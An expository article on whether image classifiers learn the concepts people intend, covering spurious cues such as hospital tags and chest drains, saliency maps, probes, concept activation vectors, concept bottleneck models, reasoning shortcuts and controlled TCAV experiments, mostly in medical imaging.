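# Checking whether the concept a model has learned is the one people intended

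## What it means for a learned concept to match the intended one

Image classifiers learn from labelled examples, but the labels do not determine which property of an image the model comes to rely on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, open with an invented case. An engineer receives a neural network that a hospital wants to use for detecting knee arthritis on X-rays. She does not know that the network relies on a hospital tag printed on the films. Its accuracy can stay high as long as the tag and the disease occur together, so she cannot detect the problem from accuracy alone. The paper also cites a real hip-fracture model whose decisions relied on the type of scanner. People use interpretability tools, which reveal some of what happens between the image and the answer, to check whether a model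 has learned what its makers intended.

### Activations, concepts and saliency maps

A neural network processes its input in layers. An X-ray enters as a grid of pixel brightnesses. The first layer combines those numbers using weights adjusted during training and passes a new list of numbers to the second layer, which does the same, and so on until the last layer produces one score for each possible answer. The numbers an image produces inside the network are called its activations. One can split the network at any layer into two functions, one from image to activations and one from activations to scores. Many of the tools work at such a split.

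A model's activations are not labelled with the concepts they represent. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount that individual units, or neurons, often respond strongly to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often look for directions instead, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. For example, images with stripes might lie further along a particular direction than images without.

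Barez and colleagues define a concept as a "distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across different contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. Someone checking a model starts instead with something she can name, such as a bone spur, and often defines it by giving examples. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) let a user define "curly" with a set of pictures of hairstyles and textures. They then trained a simple classifier to separate the model's activations for the example pictures from its activations for random ones. The direction the classifier finds is called a concept activation vector, or CAV.

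The intended concept is what people mean by the name or label they give it. The learned concept is whatever makes the model's internal signal or output for that name go up or down. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) uses "concept alignment" for the degree to which a concept activation vector (CAV) captures the intended concept. It also notes that researchers scrutinise directions an algorithm has discovered on its own but rarely question the ones they have trained and named themselves.

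A saliency map is easier to look at than a direction. The basic kind shows how fast the model's score for a class, here "arthritis", changes as each pixel's value changes, which is the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel. Software overlays the large values on the image in bright or warm colours. Grad-CAM, a variant common in radiology, measures the same kind of sensitivity at a late layer that still keeps the rough layout of the image, so its patches of colour are coarser. If the patch covers the tag and the joint is not highlighted, the engineer has reason for alarm.

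A map shows where in an image the model is sensitive, but not what it is sensitive to there. Colour over a joint would look much the same whether the model responded to a bone spur or to the contrast of the film at that spot. A map may also fail to reflect how the model works. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, separates plausible explanations, which match what a clinician expects, from faithful ones, which match the computation the model performed. It describes an experiment in which several widely used methods produced similar maps before and after researchers randomised the model's learned weights. The maps apparently followed edges and textures in the image. The review also reports a mammography benchmark that checked whether the peak of a map fell inside the lesion that experts had outlined. Three methods scored 0.41, 0.35 and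 0.30 out of 1.

### Represented, used, and resting on the right evidence

Suppose the engineer wants to know how the model handles bone spurs, one of the signs of arthritis. She can ask whether the model represents them, meaning that its activations differ consistently between films with spurs and films without. She can also ask whether the model uses spurs in its decisions, and whether the spur signal comes from the bone at the edge of the joint or from something else in the film.

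The usual test for representation is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the concept from the activations. (The classifier behind a CAV is one.) A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that later layers use it, as Barez and colleagues argue at length. The network could encode spurs and still rely on the tag. Some philosophical work makes use part of the definition of representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's proposal that a system represents something only if it uses the information for the task at hand.

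Testing whether a model uses a concept requires intervening on the model, or at least calculating what an intervention would do. Kim and colleagues calculate whether a tiny step along the CAV would raise the score for a class. The TCAV score is the share of that class's images for which it would. Amnesic probing goes further and deletes the direction. If *h* is the list of activations and *w* the probe's direction, it replaces *h* with *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²)*w*, which leaves nothing along *w*, and then measures how far performance falls. A large fall is evidence that the model uses the concept, but the absence of one proves little, because the model may hold the same information somewhere else.

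Neither kind of test shows what the signal depends on. If the tag drives the "spur" direction, the probe will succeed and the TCAV score may be high, but both results will be about the tag. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed that this is a practical concern by training probes without any examples of the target concept that were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones. One way to catch this fault is to check the signal's location. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes separate measures for whether a concept that a method reports is present in the image and whether the signal for it lies where a person would place it. On the concept-based models tested, the match with human understanding was "surprisingly poor".

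### Five kinds of mismatch

A model may learn a proxy, a different feature that tends to occur with the intended concept in the data. The standard medical example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) explains that popular collections of chest X-rays often contain films taken after treatment. Many patients with the diagnosis therefore have a visible chest drain, and a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. A proxy is a shortcut when the model relies on it and it fails once conditions change. The drain fails as a proxy for newly arrived patients, who don't have one yet and most need the diagnosis. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists hospital-specific markers, differences in image resolution and demographic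 attributes as other possible proxies. *RoentMod* (2025) argues that the usual ways of training chest X-ray models also encourage them to use one disease finding as a proxy for another that correlates with it.

Sometimes both the intended concept and a second concept drive the signal. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from melanoma detection, where a model's signal for colour patterns that indicate a lesion may be mixed up with natural variation in skin tone. This is usually called entanglement, and *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) gives it a strict definition. The concept activation vector for one concept is entangled with a second concept if every example image of the second concept lies further along the vector than every comparison image without that second concept. Anyone who then measures the model's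 sensitivity to the first concept unknowingly includes the effect of the second.

A learned concept can also be too narrow or too wide. A model trained mostly on treated patients might learn "collapsed lung with a drain" instead of "collapsed lung". It would then miss collapsed lungs with no drain, but so would a model that follows the chest drain alone. A film with a drain and a healthy lung distinguishes the two, because only the model that follows the drain alone would report a collapsed lung. Nicolson and colleagues describe a concept narrowed by position, in which a vector stands for stripes on the right of the image and not for stripes in general. A concept of "bone spur" would be too wide if its signal rose for any bright fragment near the joint, including calcium deposits in the cartilage.

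A subtler fault is leakage, where a concept's value carries information beyond whether the concept is present. It matters most in concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then make the final prediction from them. For example, a model might give "lesion present" a value of 0.83 for one patient and 0.91 for another. Both values mean that a lesion is present, but if the difference tracks the patient's age, the final stage can use age, and a doctor who reads "lesion present" will misunderstand the basis for the diagnosis. Models often learn to leak information in training because it makes the final prediction more accurate, according to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025). However, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that when the named concepts are not sufficient for the task, it is unclear under which definition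 of interpretability leakage makes a model less interpretable. For the narrower purpose of checking whether a concept's name matches its meaning, leakage still seems to be a mismatch, because the value contains more information than the name indicates.

Finally, the model may learn the intended concept but use it wrongly. Kim and colleagues examined a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). One type of aneurysm had a relatively high TCAV score for grade 1, although doctors associate it with a higher grade. Consistent with this, the model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The medical expert they consulted accepted the concept but wanted the model to give it less weight at grade 1.

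### From a check to a correction

A check is useful only if somebody can act on the result, and in practice checking and correcting form a loop. First, a person states what is intended, using a written definition, a set of example images, an outline around the sign on the film, or a list of the signs that ought to count for each diagnosis. A tool then shows evidence about the model, such as a saliency map, the images that lie furthest along a direction, or prototypes (stored examples or image parts that some models compare with new inputs). The person confirms or rejects the match. If she rejects it, she or a colleague changes the model, the data or the label, and the check starts again.

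*Reveal to Revise* (2023) proposed a four-step procedure for medical images: reveal a weakness, locate the artefact responsible, revise the model and evaluate it again. Pahde and colleagues extended it two years later and tested it on four medical tasks, including melanoma detection. In their skin images, rulers tend to appear beside malignant lesions. They grouped the classifier's neurons by how the model used them and examined the outlying groups, one of which responded to rulers and another to a bluish tint. Their procedure trains a concept activation vector (CAV) on a few images of such an artefact, then ranks the remaining images by how far their activations lie along it. People inspect the highest-ranked images, correct missing or wrong labels, and retrain the CAV. The improved CAV helps to mark the artefact within each image and to suppress the model's reliance on it.

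Pahde and colleagues point out that unusual behaviour may be clinically valid but rarely needed by the model, and only a domain expert can tell whether it is valid. Suppressing an artefact can also damage a valid concept entangled with it. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) argue that deleting an unwanted concept may not be enough, because the remaining concepts may still carry part of its information, or the model may have relied on it so heavily that it performs badly without it. They therefore retrain the model after an expert has marked the concepts to remove. Other designs allow quite local corrections. In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) let a person remove a prototype, add one, or change which concepts it counts as evidence for.

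### Testing a suspicion and finding an unsuspected fault

The engineer's options depend heavily on whether she already suspects the tag. If she does, she can collect films that carry it and draw saliency maps for the diagnosis it goes with, or build a CAV for the tag and test it against that diagnosis. Adebayo and colleagues recommend this approach. In their experiments, such tools could confirm a visible signal named in advance but could not reliably expose an unknown one. Every method they tested requires the user to supply the hypothesis. If the engineer has no such suspicion, she may well draw her maps on films from a clinic that does not use the tag, where the maps cannot show it.

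Other methods try to do without the hypothesis. Pahde and colleagues, for example, group neurons and look for whatever stands apart. This can miss a shortcut that dominates the model's behaviour, because such a shortcut does not stand apart. A timestamp the researchers had planted in images of the gut and static noise planted in heart tracings did not always show up clearly as outliers. A planted change in the brightness of chest X-rays was hard to see in one view and easy to see in another. Every artefact they considered turned up under at least one method, but they had planted several themselves and knew of others from earlier work, which gave them a large advantage over an engineer who doesn't know what to look for.

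The same divide applies to automated checkers. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses 1,152 chest X-rays, half with both pneumothorax and a drain and half with neither, so that the drain perfectly predicts the label. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many, and kept the 120 features (of 12,288) that best separated the two groups. A language model without access to drain labels then scored how spurious each feature was. In one version, its instructions asked whether the feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. In the other, they asked only whether it marked a cue that is not itself evidence of pneumothorax. The first version tests a suspicion the researchers already hold, while the second requires the language model to identify the drain without being told to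 look for it.

Even when a search for unintended cues succeeds, someone must recognise what it has found. People can do this for visible objects such as rulers and drains. But networks can also exploit faint cues that are not obvious to people, as *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work, and attributes such as age, sex and race have acted as unintended predictors in chest X-rays and mammograms. An expert could look at the evidence for such a cue and see nothing wrong.

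## Why correct answers do not show which concept was learned

Suppose the engineer tests the hospital's network on 1,000 knee X-rays, of which 500 show arthritis. The tag appears on 475 of the diseased films and 25 of the healthy ones. A model that reports arthritis if and only if it finds the tag gets 475 diseased and 475 healthy films right, a score of 95%. Its 50 errors are all the films on which the tag doesn't match the disease, namely the 25 diseased films without a tag and the 25 healthy films with one.

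A score of 95% would not look odd, since a model that examines the joint and misses some faint cases could reach it too. Scoring the 50 films separately would reveal the difference. But if the test set doesn't include them, the tag model and a model that recognises arthritis perfectly both score 100% on the remaining 950. The two models give the same answer on every one of these films, so any other figure computed from their answers will also match. Testing another 100,000 films of the same kind would not distinguish them. But at a clinic that prints no tags, the tag model would call every knee healthy.

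### How much a clean test rules out

Such disagreements probably occur in many test sets, but rarely. If a model fails on a share *p* of cases, the chance that it passes *n* random cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate consistent with no failures, at 95% confidence. This rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after 60 cases without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 5%, which is the tag model's rate. If films arrive in the same proportions as in the example, about one batch of 60 in every 22 will contain no disagreement, and the tag model will pass.

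The engineer learns more by deliberately collecting films where the tag and the disease disagree. If the model gets 60 of 60 such films right, that puts an upper bound of about 5% on its failure rate for films of this kind. She would need around 1,200 random films to find that many. Either way, the bound applies only to films from the same source as the test, so it gives no assurance about a new clinic.

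### When only one concept is left

A concept is identifiable if only one possible concept fits both the data and the design of the model. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) studies models that infer a rule from examples in their prompt. It starts with every rule the model could be looking for, eliminates those that contradict an example, and counts how many examples it takes until the remaining rules all behave alike. That number depends on the particular sequence of examples as well as on the rule. If the tag and the disease agreed on every film in a sequence, the remaining rules would never all behave alike, however long the sequence was.

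The researchers could make this count because they wrote the list of candidate rules themselves. Nobody can write such a list for a deep network that takes in pixels, but an engineer can still eliminate some candidates through design. For example, blanking out the corner of the film where the tag sits eliminates "tag" as a candidate, so fewer rules fit the same 950 films.

Partial overlap between concepts is harder to judge. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, note that no method can separate two completely correlated concepts without extra assumptions, but that a couple of examples where one concept appears without the other make separation possible in theory. They tested this on two language models, using generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and made pairs such as "positive" and "science" occur together more and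 more often. Probes performed steadily up to a correlation of 0.5 and got worse beyond it. The tag and the disease in the 1,000 films correlate at 0.9, above that level. One type of sparse autoencoder kept its score even at complete correlation, because it was trained on the differences between paired sentences, which contain information that single sentences do not.

### Right answers from wrongly assigned concepts

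The tag misleads because of a coincidence in the data, but neuro-symbolic systems have a second source of ambiguity that remains even when the data are complete. In these systems, a neural network assigns concepts to an image, and a rule written by people works out the answer from them. Training usually rewards only correct answers. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the problem, gives the example of a car that must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports "red light" for every pedestrian and "pedestrian" for every red light still stops whenever it should. Adding images of every possible combination would not correct the swap, because the rule treats the two concepts alike.

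They call this a reasoning shortcut. The system gives accurate answers that obey the rule, but it reaches them using concepts it has matched to the wrong things. This becomes harmful when someone reuses the concepts. For example, if the same network drives an ambulance whose rule allows it to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

If the rule gives the same answer for two different combinations of concepts, we can change a network that assigns every concept correctly so that it reports the second combination wherever it should report the first. Its answers stay the same, so the correct network is not the only one with a perfect score, even with infinite data. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) contains an early theorem showing this. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) adds that better training or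 more examples can in principle remove concept errors that reduce accuracy, but the errors described here do not reduce it.

For small tasks, one can count the relabellings that keep every answer right. If the task is to say whether two bits differ, there are four possible pairs, so a network could relabel them in 4⁴ = 256 ways. The answers stay right only if 00 and 11 each become 00 or 11, and 01 and 10 each become 01 or 10. That leaves 16 relabellings, one of which is intended. If the network has to process each bit separately, only two remain, the intended one and the one that swaps 0 and 1 in both bits. If the task is instead to add the bits, and the network uses one recogniser for both, only the intended one remains. So whether a concept is identifiable depends on the task and the architecture as much as on the data.

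Many concept bottleneck models also learn the final rule, which allows more shortcuts. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, consider a model that sees two handwritten digits and predicts whether their sum is odd. With digits from 0 to 4, they count 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the model learns it.

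Possible shortcuts do not always occur, but they did in these experiments. On the odd-or-even task with all ten digits, a system that had the correct rule from the start had an F1 score of 0.99 for its answers and 0.43 for the digits it reported. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and counts both missed cases and false alarms.) When asked for the sum itself, a task that provably allows no shortcuts in this set-up, the same system scored 0.98 for its answers and 0.99 for the digits.

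### What labels, separated examples and interventions add

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts themselves, and even a few labels can help a lot. In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), a network trained with only the sums of digit pairs as labels can read every pair adding up to 10 as an 8 and a 2. One labelled image of each digit removes this ambiguity. In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) trained several models separately and then swapped their concept detectors. With full concept labels on bird photographs, the swap reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. On an artificial task, as they gave the concept labels less weight in training, each model's own accuracy stayed almost perfect, but accuracy after a swap and agreement with the true concepts fell to chance.

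A failed swap is a useful warning, and detecting it requires no concept labels. A successful swap is weaker evidence that the models learned the intended concept, because two models trained on the same films could both have learned the tag instead.

Labelling the concepts does not guarantee that a model combines them correctly. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck model on every kind of digit pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can fit such data by coding each digit as 1 if odd and 0 if even, then subtracting the second code from the first, but this gives wrong answers for the missing kind. Without extra supervision, their model's answers scored 0.99 on the kinds of pair it had seen and 0.01 on the missing kind. Concept labels alone raised the score on the missing kind to 0.40, and adding direct training of the rule on the true digits raised it to 0.97.

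Concept labels have the same problem as diagnosis labels, because a spur detector that follows the tag may agree with the "bone spur" labels as often as a correct one does. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) states that the field still has no systematic way to assess whether such models learn concepts as intended or through spurious correlations. According to Marconato and colleagues, ruling out every shortcut requires, in the worst case, labels for all combinations of concepts, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts.

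One way to rule out a rival concept is to add separated examples to the training data, which are examples where the rival and the intended concept give different answers. In one of the survey's illustrations, the training set has two items: a 4 and a 5 that sum to 9, and a 3 and a 2 that sum to 5. Many wrong readings of the digits fit both. Adding two 5s that sum to 10, and a 5 and a 3 that sum to 8, leaves only the correct reading. Films of untagged patients with arthritis would help the engineer rule out the rival in the same way. No such example exists for the car under its own rule, because pedestrians and red lights always call for the same action. The car needs concept labels, or a second task in which the difference matters.

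Interventions can test what a signal affects or what causes it. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, distinguish two kinds that act on the concept values inside a model. One corrects a mistake by replacing a value with the true one, and the other sets a value to a constant to measure how much the answer depends on it. Neither necessarily exposes a car that confuses red lights with pedestrians. Setting "red light" to yes makes the car stop, as it would in a correct system. If a person looks at an image of a pedestrian and corrects both values, the car still stops. The person notices the confusion only by comparing the original values with the image.

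We can tell the candidate concepts apart by editing the input, for example by erasing the tag and leaving the knee unchanged. If the spur signal collapses, the tag was driving it. The edit must change only one thing, and edits to a model's activations often change more. When Mueller and colleagues manipulated the feature most closely tied to one concept, other concepts frequently changed too, even though standard correlation measures had rated the features as well separated.

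### Formal definitions of alignment

Several groups have tried to define a match between human and model concepts precisely enough to test. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) gives a causal definition, based on the view that a concept is interpretable only if it lets the model and a person communicate. Bortolotti and colleagues define "intended semantics" for a whole concept-based model. Under their definition, each learned concept must equal one true concept, though its name or order may differ. The final rule must undo any such change and give the correct answer in every case.

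Barbiero and colleagues (2025) call a model fully interpretable to a person if two routes give the same answer for every input. The first runs the model and translates its answer into human terms. The second translates the input into human terms and lets the person work out the answer. Checking every input directly is impractical, since there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible images of even ten by ten black or white pixels. Replacing the pixels with ten yes-or-no concepts leaves 1,024 cases, but this works only if the concepts carry everything in the image that matters for the answer. Even then, the concepts' names can be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the model swaps the Latin words for "zero" and "one" and both routes still agree, so choosing the right translation takes additional information.

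*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) makes shared meaning one of four conditions for an interpretable model. It treats alignment as Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of possible model settings and updates it using concept values that people supply. This describes the ambiguity well but does not remove it, because if the supplied values fit both the spur and the tag, the updated range will include models of both kinds. The paper reports no experiments.

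A later proposal, *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), is closer to something the engineer could try. It defines what a concept means to a person by the changes that make it apply more strongly. If an alteration *g* raises the person's score for every input *x*, so that *c*ₕ(*g*(*x*)) > *c*ₕ(*x*), it must also raise the model's score. Enlarging a bone spur should therefore raise the spur signal, and a model that follows only the tag fails this test. A model that responds to both the spur and the tag would pass, but it could fail if the alteration also erased the tag. The definition covers all such alterations, though a tester can try only those she thinks of and can produce convincingly.

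Bortolotti and colleagues prove that if a task admits no shortcut in which every combination of concepts maps to a single other one, then any model that fits the data as well as possible has the intended semantics. The theorem assumes that the image determines which concepts are present, that the concepts determine the answer, and that the model cannot improve its fit by spreading probability over several combinations. Handwritten digits nearly meet the first two assumptions, but knee X-rays often will not, because radiologists can disagree about a faint spur and a diagnosis may rest on signs missing from the concept list. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules that link concepts to answers. Software can check before training whether such rules allow only one assignment, but someone has to write the rules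 down first, and most diagnoses have no complete set.

The definitions also tend to treat what people mean by a concept as fixed. *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment* (2026) defines perfect alignment as two concepts being equal at every moment with probability 1, and explicitly assumes that people's meanings stay the same over time. The 2026 condition on alterations likewise refers to one person's scores. If two radiologists use different criteria for "bone spur", a model can be aligned with one and misaligned with the other.

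## Controlled tests of concept activation vectors

A precise definition of a concept doesn't show whether a network has a signal for it, or where that signal is. Kim and colleagues' TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) is a popular way to look for one. Several groups have since tried it on networks and images they set up themselves, so that they knew what a correct result would look like.

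### From example images to a score

Suppose the engineer wants to know whether the hospital's network uses bone spurs to diagnose arthritis. She collects films that show spurs and a set of random films, passes both through the network, and records the activations at one layer. She then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The CAV is the vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the spur films. She does not need to retrain the network or have its training data. Kim and colleagues used just thirty pictures per concept from a search engine to find that "arms" mattered to a photo classifier's "dumbbell" class.

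The next step measures how sensitive the diagnosis is to the vector. Let *f*(*x*) be the activations for film *x*, *h* the function that turns activations into the score for arthritis, and *v* the CAV scaled to length 1. The sensitivity is the directional derivative

*S*(*x*) = lim (ε→0) [*h*(*f*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *h*(*f*(*x*))] / ε = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

The gradient ∇*h* gives how fast the arthritis score changes with each activation, and its dot product with *v*, written *S*(*x*), is the rate of change along the CAV. The TCAV score is the share of arthritis films for which *S*(*x*) is above zero.

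For example, suppose a layer has only two neurons and a CAV of (0.6, 0.8), and three arthritis films have gradients (2, −1), (1, −2) and (0, 1). The first film's sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the others are −1.0 and 0.8. Two of the three are positive, so the TCAV score is 2/3. If the −1.0 were −100, the TCAV score would still be 2/3, although a small step along the CAV would now lower the arthritis score on average. This is because the TCAV score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities. Kim and colleagues noted that one could use a measure that also includes their size.

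Any set of images, even a random one, produces a concept activation vector (CAV). To screen out meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues train the CAV many times, typically 500, against different batches of random images. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. They apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses, so with two hypotheses a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025. The test removed "dotted", which had a high score for zebras in one layer of a photo classifier.

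A CAV can pass the test even when its effect is small. If the scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.512 over 500 runs is enough. A CAV can also pass when it represents something other than the concept it is named after. Only the random images change between runs, so if every spur film carries the hospital's tag, a CAV that follows the tag can pass easily.

Related concepts often give similar vectors, so Kim and colleagues also trained relative CAVs, which separate images of one concept from images of related ones, such as stripes from dots and mesh. They did this for the zebras and for the signs of diabetic retinopathy.

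A person can check the CAV itself by sorting images by how similar their activations are to it. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when an image's activations point the same way as the CAV and 0 when they are at right angles to it. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", and the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits in the CEO pictures. They also sorted pictures of neckties using a vector for "model women", and the top three showed women wearing neckties. The engineer can sort her films the same way if some of them show only the tag or only a spur.

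### The caption experiment

To test the scores against a known answer, Kim and colleagues made a set of pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each. They trained four networks, each on pictures with a different level of caption noise. With no noise, every cab picture had the word "cab" at the bottom. At a noise level of 0.3, each caption had a 30% chance of being a random word, such as "rabbit". A network could learn to classify the pictures from the object, the caption or both.

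The researchers did not know for certain whether each network used the object or the caption, so they estimated this by testing the networks on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have relied on the object. They then built one CAV from each class's pictures and another from its captions, with the rest of the pixels shuffled. For cabs, the caption-free test indicated that all four networks relied more on the object, and the TCAV scores matched this result. For cucumbers, both reliance on the object and the object's TCAV score rose as the captions became noisier.

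Another experiment tested whether people could tell from saliency maps if the picture or the caption was more important to a network. Fifty raters recruited online each completed six tasks about a single network, one for each combination of the three classes and two types of map. In each task, a rater looked at four pictures with their maps, then rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network and how confident they felt. The maps conveyed which was more important only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Raters were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one type of map conveyed the right answer, the other type did not.

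This is good evidence against relying on those maps, but weaker evidence that TCAV helps people. The raters never saw a TCAV score (a later blinded study did include TCAV), so the experiment compares people's reading of the maps with a score calculated by TCAV. The researchers also knew that the object and the caption were the only concepts they needed to test, and could make clean examples of each.

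### Layers, entanglement and position

Nicolson and colleagues tested concept activation vectors under less tidy conditions. They generated images containing several shapes and controlled the colour, texture and position of each, so they knew which properties defined a class. They also used networks trained on ordinary photographs.

Someone who builds a CAV must choose a layer, and the choice can reverse the result. In one network trained on the generated images, the score for "cross" indicated a positive influence on a class at one layer and a negative one at the next. Yet the classifiers used to build the shape vectors were more than 93% accurate at every layer. In a photo classifier, "striped" appeared to have a positive influence on the classes "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer, but not at earlier layers.

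There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Let *g* be the computation between two layers. A vector *v*₁ in the earlier layer and a vector *v*₂ in the later one have the same effect only if *g*(*a* + *v*₁) = *g*(*a*) + *v*₂ for the activations *a* of every image. For a smooth *g*, Nicolson and colleagues proved that this requires *g* to be a linear function plus a function that repeats each time its input moves by *v*₁. A trained network is unlikely to meet that condition. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that CAVs from different layers capture different parts of a concept.

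The layers split evenly on the direction of influence for only 5.5% of the concept and class pairs in the generated images and 2.1% in the photographs. But at least a quarter of the layers gave the opposite direction from the rest for 23% and 14% of pairs, respectively, so a result from a single layer may well differ from the result in most layers.

Entanglement between concepts can raise the TCAV score of a concept the network does not use. In one version of the generated images, every red shape was a triangle, although triangles also came in other colours. The class "striped triangles" depended only on texture and shape, and the network recognised all 2,374 test images that contained one, so it probably did not use redness. The TCAV score for "red" was high anyway, because the "red" and "triangle" vectors had become similar. When any colour could occur with any shape, only "striped" and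 "triangle" scored high across several layers. Concepts that exclude each other also affect one another's vectors. The "red" vector partly represented "not blue" and "not green", because no shape had two colours.

Position affects a CAV because the list of activations roughly records where things are in the image. Nicolson and colleagues rearrange the CAV into the layout of the layer and compute its length at each position. A vector trained on images with stripes only on the left is long on the left and close to zero elsewhere. This dependence on position can help an investigator who expects it. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the score for stripes on the left was high, while the score for stripes on the right often did not differ from chance, consistent with the class definition.

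### A melanoma model with plausible scores

Nicolson and colleagues trained a melanoma classifier and built CAVs for 12 clinical concepts that experts had labelled, such as irregular streaks. With random skin images as the comparison set, the classifiers used to calculate the vectors reached only 50–65% accuracy, where 50% is chance. *FastCAV* (2025), which proposes a faster way to calculate the vectors, repeats the usual interpretation of such low accuracy, that the network has not sufficiently learned the concept. Comparing each concept with images that experts had marked as lacking it raised accuracy to 60–75%. Classifiers for possible false cues, including rulers and dark corners, reached 80–90%.

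Irregular signs had high TCAV scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and the scores were similar with either comparison set. Checking the scores only against medical knowledge would therefore not have revealed a problem. But with the "absent" images, the vector for regular vascular structures was most similar to the vector for irregular ones. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that this happened because the two vectors shared a comparison set, and they concluded that neither set of clinical vectors gave meaningful scores. A milder interpretation is that both vectors partly represent the presence of vessels, since both groups of lesions contain visible vessels and the comparison images do not. Even then, neither vector isolates regularity, the property that matters for the diagnosis.

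An accurate CAV can still leave a concept's influence unclear. The ruler's score indicated a positive influence on melanoma predictions at one layer and a negative influence at another, though the two vectors' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. Nicolson and colleagues drew no conclusion about the ruler. They recommend building CAVs at several layers, checking that related concepts have the expected similarities, and inspecting where in the image each vector is strong.

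### The choice of examples

Different example images can also give one concept different vectors. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues built two CAVs for each of 32 concepts in the same scene classifier, one from each of two public photo collections, ADE20k and Pascal. The vectors separated their concepts well in both collections, averaging 92% and 88% respectively, where 50% is chance and 100% is a perfect ranking. Yet the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was below 0.1, and for "rock" it was slightly negative.

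Other methods gave similar results. One of them names each neuron after the concept it responds to most. It gave 60 of the 123 neurons tested very different names depending on whether it used images from ADE20k or Pascal. One neuron was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The researchers suspect that differences between the two collections caused this. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones.

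A CAV can also depend strongly on the random images used to represent the absence of the concept, as Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show mathematically in *Concept activation vectors*. The choice of these images is fairly arbitrary, and earlier work had largely overlooked it.

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing examples that resemble the network's training data. This is sensible, but films from the engineer's own hospital also carry its tags, so she would still need examples that separate the concept from the tags, and there may be few of them.

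*Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (Nicolson, 2024) describes an alternative, TextCAVs, which creates concept vectors from words instead of labelled images. CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space, turns the words into a vector, and a trained linear map converts it into a vector in the activation space of the network under study. Nicolson used the method to debug a chest X-ray classifier. The method avoids collecting example images, but the vector's meaning depends on what CLIP associates with the words and on how well the linear map preserves it.

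### Hard concepts and long lists

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" assumes that the network recognises those objects first. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how hard such concepts are to learn, using average precision adjusted to make common and rare labels comparable. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in a widely used collection and 37.5% for the scene classes they are used to explain. For bird photographs, the figures were 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. One method explained "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, by five concepts that were all harder to learn, ranging from "toilet" at 39.9% to "screen door" at 9.6%.

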